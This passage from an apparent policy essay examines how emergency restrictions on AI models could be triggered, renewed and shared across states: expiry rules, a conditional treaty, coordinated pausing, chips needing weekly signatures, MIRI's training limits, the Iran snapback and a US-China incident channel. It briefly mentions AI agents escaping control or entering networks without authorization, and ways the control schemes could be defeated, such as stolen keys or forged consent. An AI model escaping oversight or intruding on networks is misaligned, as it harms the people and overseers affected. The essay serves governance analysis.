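The expiry date has had some effect. Nobody seems to have ended or renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency, so it apparently lapsed. An expiry date ends powers that everyone has forgotten, but it is a weak check on an official who wants to keep a power and can renew it by signing a notice. Diamond gives the example of the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 and extended a year later with no further explanation.

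Renewal under the FRONTIER Act is stricter, because it requires a written finding on current facts and a court can review it, whereas courts often decline to review the declaration of a national emergency. A weakness of both laws is that the official who wants the restriction also decides whether it continues. A Secretary in a hurry could re-sign last quarter's finding with a new date, and the developer would have to sue to show that nobody had re-examined the facts.

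Reform bills would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress approves it. This works despite *Chadha*, because a President who wants to keep an emergency will sign the resolution that extends it. Representative Chip Roy's June 2026 draft of the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would end an emergency on the earliest of several dates, including any that Congress or the President sets. Representative Steve Cohen's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would also rewrite the rules on declaring and renewing emergencies. Earlier versions of the reform, which the Niskanen Center supported, required the President to report every six months.

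Those earlier versions exempted emergencies that rest only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The exemption is large, since all but a few current emergencies involve that law, according to the Brennan Center.

Supporters of reform disagree about its prospects. In April 2026, Diamond expected Trump to veto any such bill and saw almost no chance of legislation for three years. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (November 2026) argues that Congress now has an opportunity to begin. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) lists short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review among the proposals. An AI bill can adopt the same default from the start, which is easier than taking a power back from a President who already has it.

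### When the order ends and the danger does not

People who worry that restrictions won't be activated when needed object, conversely, that an expiry date treats the danger as temporary, even though a model's abilities stay in its weights. The Kill Switch Act even requires a company under an order to preserve those weights. That is sensible for investigators, but it means the company could put the same model back on sale as soon as the order ended.

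Each renewal is also a chance for a needed order to lapse. Suppose a model remains dangerous and officials have a 90 percent chance of renewing the order properly each time. They might miss a renewal because a test is late, a new Secretary has other priorities, or the company has lobbied well. On the FRONTIER Act's longest timetable, an order needs three renewals to last a year and seven to last two. The chance that it is still in force would be 73 percent after one year (0.9³) and 48 percent after two (0.9⁷).

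Officials also miss renewal deadlines by oversight. The Brennan Center notes that an emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the President's renewal notice came late. He renewed it anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who missed the deadline might be unable to do the same, because the bill allows renewal only before an order lapses, and a new final order only while a provisional one is in effect. If the danger hasn't changed, the Secretary arguably couldn't issue another provisional order either, because the bill bars repeating one without materially different facts. A missed deadline could then leave a dangerous model permanently unrestricted.

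The bar should stay, but the drafter could add an exception that lets the Secretary revive a lapsed final order once, within, say, 14 days, if the Secretary makes a new finding and explains the delay.

A similar exception could apply if an independent test is under way when the order is due to expire. The order could then continue for up to 21 days, or longer if the developer delayed access to the model. Without the longer extension, a developer could escape the restriction by being slow to cooperate.

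Renewal would also be easier to get right if officials re-examined only what can change. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability could stand until the developer offers evidence against it, but officials need to review the safeguards and conditions outside the model at each renewal. Software companies may have fixed the flaws that the model was good at exploiting, or equally capable models may have become so common that restricting this one achieves little. Either change could justify lifting the order even though the model is unchanged.

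Restrictions can end in stages. After a suspension, vetted users could get access first, with general release following a month without serious incidents. Publication of the weights should come last, because nobody can recall them. A developer could post them online in a one-day gap between two orders, so the rule could forbid publication for 30 days after any order lapses. That delay would do the developer little harm if the model is safe.

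If a restriction is still necessary after a year, an ordinary regulation is probably more appropriate than the emergency procedure, because the danger has become a permanent feature of models of that kind. The regulation could set the safeguards that all such models need, after public comment and without a renewal deadline every 90 days. The activation rule could require the agency to propose this regulation by the second renewal. Writing it might take a year or more, so the emergency order would have to remain available in the meantime.

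A developer could fairly object that each of these devices lets officials keep a restriction in place longer. The objection is weaker if someone other than the Secretary has to agree to the extension. For example, the Secretary could be allowed to renew an order once alone but need an independent commission's approval for every later renewal. After a year, the restriction could require approval by a simple majority in Congress.

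## Sharing control between states and other independent parties

A vote in Congress can keep a model off the market only where American law applies. If the danger comes from a whole class of models, a halt in one country mostly gives developers elsewhere time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. These are rough guesses about when others would reach today's frontier, and dangerous models may still be some way beyond it.

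### Why activation across borders is harder

An American developer can challenge the Secretary of Commerce before a judge whose ruling binds them both. States have no equivalent, because the International Court of Justice hears disputes between them only if they consent, and it has no police to enforce its judgments.

The states that matter most are also rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise has to hold after AI has made the United States much stronger, when breaking it might bring the country enormous gains and do it little harm. Its leaders or their aims may also have changed by then. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.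 A promise to halt training has the same weakness, because the state closest to a breakthrough has the most to gain by continuing.

Evidence is also harder to share. Companies hold the test results, which may reveal how they built a model or how to use it in an attack. An intelligence service that detects a secret training run may be unable to prove it without exposing an informant, and the accused state can dismiss an unsupported claim as an attempt to slow its AI development.

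### A treaty that waits for a finding

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) presents a plan from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, for an if-then commitment between states, including at least the United States and China. If the public AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries decided that AI had come too close to escaping human control, each signatory would halt all potentially unsafe training within its borders. The signatories would check each other's compliance.

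Systems built for one task, such as climate modelling, could continue. A general model could also continue if its developer showed a regulator that its risk of a loss of control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, a limit Otto takes from nuclear reactors. No developer could show this from experience alone, because by a standard statistical rule it would take about 150,000 years of operation without an incident (3 ÷ 0.00002) to support that figure with 95 percent confidence. The exemption would therefore depend on theoretical estimates, which Koessler and colleagues considered too unreliable to decide such cases.

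When Otto posted the plan on a forum, a commenter objected that it offered a "solution" but left the crucial details to the institutes. Otto replied that the aim was to outline a solution, and that others would have to fill in many details, including when to pause.

The proposal also leaves open how many institutes must agree. If one is enough, China's institute could halt American training. If all must agree, every government that controls its institute has a veto. Otto argues that the institutes are independent of AI companies because they are public, but being public doesn't make them independent of their governments. The American testing body, for example, is part of the Commerce Department. The treaty would be harder to manipulate if the signatories chose the tests and failing scores beforehand and had staff from rival countries run the tests together.

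### Pausing among developers

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes an arrangement that could start without a treaty. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who also pause related work. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and the developers have met agreed safety thresholds.

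Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a company stop:

| Version | Who declares the failure | What stops a company from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer | Public pressure |
| Agreement among developers | The developer, under shared terms | The agreement |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests every member's models | Its contract with the auditor |
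| Legal duty | The developer or a regulator, depending on the law | Penalties |

Coordination would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, no agreement required its competitors to do the same.

Competition law is the main legal obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. A statute requiring the pause would remove most of that problem within one country, but developers elsewhere would still need a similar law or a reason to join.

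With a shared trigger, one company's mistake can also stop the others. Suppose six developers each test one harmless model, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If any failure paused all six, there would be a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of an unnecessary pause. A lagging company might even welcome a failure that stopped the leaders. The company whose model failed should therefore pause immediately, but the others should have to stop only after a second team confirms the result.

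### Chips that need weekly permission

Both of these proposals depend on people obeying a decision to stop. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests enforcing the decision through hardware, so that the world's available computing could be cut by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. He would turn to this only if making people legally liable for the damage their AI causes proved too weak.

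In one version, each new industrial AI chip would contain a component that let it run only if it received three digital signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not authorize one device without authorizing all of them. Buterin values this because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. The scheme would not cover consumer computers.

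The proposal has no written trigger. Buterin mentions warning signs that a system near superintelligence is starting to risk catastrophe, but each of the three bodies would judge for itself when to stop signing. If any one of them stopped, the chips would shut down.

This means the chips could stop by accident. If each of the three bodies sends its weekly signature on time in 99.9 percent of weeks, and their failures are independent, an accidental stop would happen in about one year out of seven (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ = 14 percent). Accepting any two of the three signatures would almost eliminate these accidents, but then no single body could stop the chips if it saw a danger. A grace period of a few days after a missed signature would handle technical faults better, though it would also delay a deliberate halt.

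A halt is already too slow for a cyberattack like the breach at Hugging Face. If a danger appears at a random point in the week, the chips' existing permission lasts another three and a half days on average. The scheme is better suited to slowing a period of rapid AI progress than to catching an escaped agent. A halt would also stop a hospital's AI service along with a dangerous training run if both used industrial chips.

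It also would not control the chips that people already own. If those kept running, manufacturers would have to add nine times the existing capacity in locked chips before withholding signatures could cut total computing capacity by 90 percent. Buterin calls the method a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Limits from the first day

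Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations as soon as it took effect, without waiting for a trigger, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's, low enough to have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

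Under the agreement, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

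Scher and colleagues share Barnett's concern that governments may get too little warning if stricter rules apply only once a model has a dangerous capability. They add that governments would then have to control everyone who can run the model, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

The agreement would also restrict some AI research, because better methods weaken any limit on computing. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little over four years someone could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with fewer than 10²² operations, without needing permission. The drafters say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

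Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, creates some risk of authoritarian abuse and currently lacks political support. It also requires the most from people who doubt the danger, since the restrictions begin before any AI system has failed a test. A conditional treaty would be easier for them to sign, but if Scher and colleagues are right that no test gives enough warning, its restrictions would come too late. They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency between governments, which both camps could support.

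### What happens if nobody acts

Under the conditional treaty, training continues until the institutes reach a finding, so a deadlock leaves the restriction off. Buterin's chips stop unless all three bodies keep acting, so a deadlock turns the restriction on. MIRI's limits stay in place until governments agree that the danger has passed. The conditions for lifting them might include years of success in safety research and a broad consensus that the field's methods work.

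Keeping a restriction on by default doesn't always favour caution. If better methods made MIRI's training limit too loose, someone would have to approve a lower one. If both council members had to agree, a disagreement would leave the outdated limit in force.

UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, lifted earlier UN sanctions but made their return the default if any participant in the deal reported "significant non-performance". After a report, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them off, an arrangement known as the "snapback". Imposing sanctions normally takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China alone could have blocked new ones. Under the snapback, once a participant had made a report, any permanent member could bring the sanctions back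 by vetoing the resolution to keep them off, and no member could veto their return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent a complaint on 28 August 2025 saying that Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions off failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same count on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the following night, New York time.

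Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European states had skipped the deal's own procedure for disputes and had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments. The Europeans answered that they had started that procedure in 2020 and that Iran's breaches were clear. In October, Iran, Russia and China also declared that the whole resolution had expired on its original end date. The snapback overcame the veto, but it could not make Russia and China, both permanent members, accept or enforce the sanctions.

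The text must define who may complain, as an earlier attempt to use the snapback shows. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to restore UN sanctions through the snapback in 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the Council did not act on the American notice.

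States could use a similar default for AI. They could agree on a limit on training but suspend it, and let one member's complaint bring it into force after 30 days unless the others voted to keep it suspended. The complaint would have to include evidence, such as test results that another member could reproduce. The sanctions in the Iran case fell on Iran, but a general limit on training would also bind the state that complained, which would discourage false complaints. This deterrent would be stronger for the leading country than for one that was behind and had less to give up. Thirty days is also too long to wait when the danger is urgent, so the agreement might need to halt the affected project temporarily while the members considered the complaint.

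### Capture, deadlock, forgery and departure

Each design fails differently when a member is dishonest, refuses to cooperate or leaves.

| Design | Capture | Deadlock | Forged or coerced consent | A party that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | A government tells its institute what to find | Training continues | Pressure on an institute produces a false all-clear | Can resume training |
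| Coordinated pausing | An auditor depends on the companies it tests | Companies keep working | A company hides a failed test | Gains on those that pause |
| Weekly signatures | One captured body can stop the chips | Chips stop | A stolen key can replace a refused signature | Chips stop until someone replaces its key |
| MIRI's agreement | The two leading states favour themselves | Existing limits stay | A state hides chips or research | Can restart quickly if it keeps its chips |
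| Snapback | A member complains to hurt a rival | The restriction returns | A false complaint starts the clock | May lose its right to complain |

Requiring three signatures gives less protection against forgery when two bodies are willing to sign and the third refuses, because someone who wants the chips to run then has to steal or coerce only the third signature. Each body could split its key among several officials in different countries, so that no single theft or arrest would be enough to produce a signature. It should also publish every decision to sign or refuse, because a signature without a matching decision would reveal a forgery.

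Someone must be able to replace a lost key or a body that has closed, and whoever holds that power could take over the system. Requiring the other two bodies to approve a replacement, after a public delay of perhaps a month, would limit the danger. The chips would need a way to keep running in the meantime, or closing one body would shut down all the chips.

Stopping a state from leaving is hardest, since states can usually withdraw from treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. How much notice helps depends on what the departing state already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan a country with existing chips might move quickly towards superintelligence, whereas if the chips and their supply chain were destroyed, rebuilding them might take a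 decade or more. They chose to leave the chips in place to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on inspections and the threat of enforcement. An agreement could at least require inspectors to stay and the limits to remain in force until the notice period ended.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the U.S. announcement calls the technology "super intelligence". Either government could use the channel to send a warning, but the announcements don't commit either country to restrict anything after receiving one.

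It is also unclear what would count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country is a likely threshold. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If Chan is right, the two governments might not have had to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

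Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would make this a federal duty in the United States, but it isn't law. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US-China talks to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would be a step towards a trigger for stricter restrictions, because two governments can't act on the same test result if they disagree about what it measures.

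Presidents Trump and Xi promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement is a standing principle about the use of AI and includes no trigger for restricting a model.

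Trump's remarks suggest that he might accept a brief, narrow restriction but probably not MIRI's agreement. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as favouring "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, ANI (2026) reported. Evaluators with inside access could supply much better evidence for a shared trigger, but a promise to admit them doesn't oblige either company to stop when evaluators find a danger at the other.

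The incident channel could support a modest first trigger, such as this invented one:

> If an AI system enters a computer network in the other country without permission, the government of the country where its developer is based shall notify the other government within 24 hours of learning of the entry. It shall also make the developer stop the system for 72 hours and preserve the records.

The country whose network was breached could check the claim against its own records, so neither side would have to rely entirely on the other's intelligence. Either government could send a complaint through the channel, and the 72-hour stop would begin unless the other government showed that the system was not responsible. As in the snapback, the restriction would take effect by default, and it is small enough that a mistake would do little harm.

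Espionage would be the hardest part to negotiate. The two countries hack each other, and neither would report an intrusion by its own spies. If the rule exempted deliberate operations, a government could avoid the stop by claiming that an escaped AI agent's attack was its own operation, though it would then have to accept responsibility for the attack.
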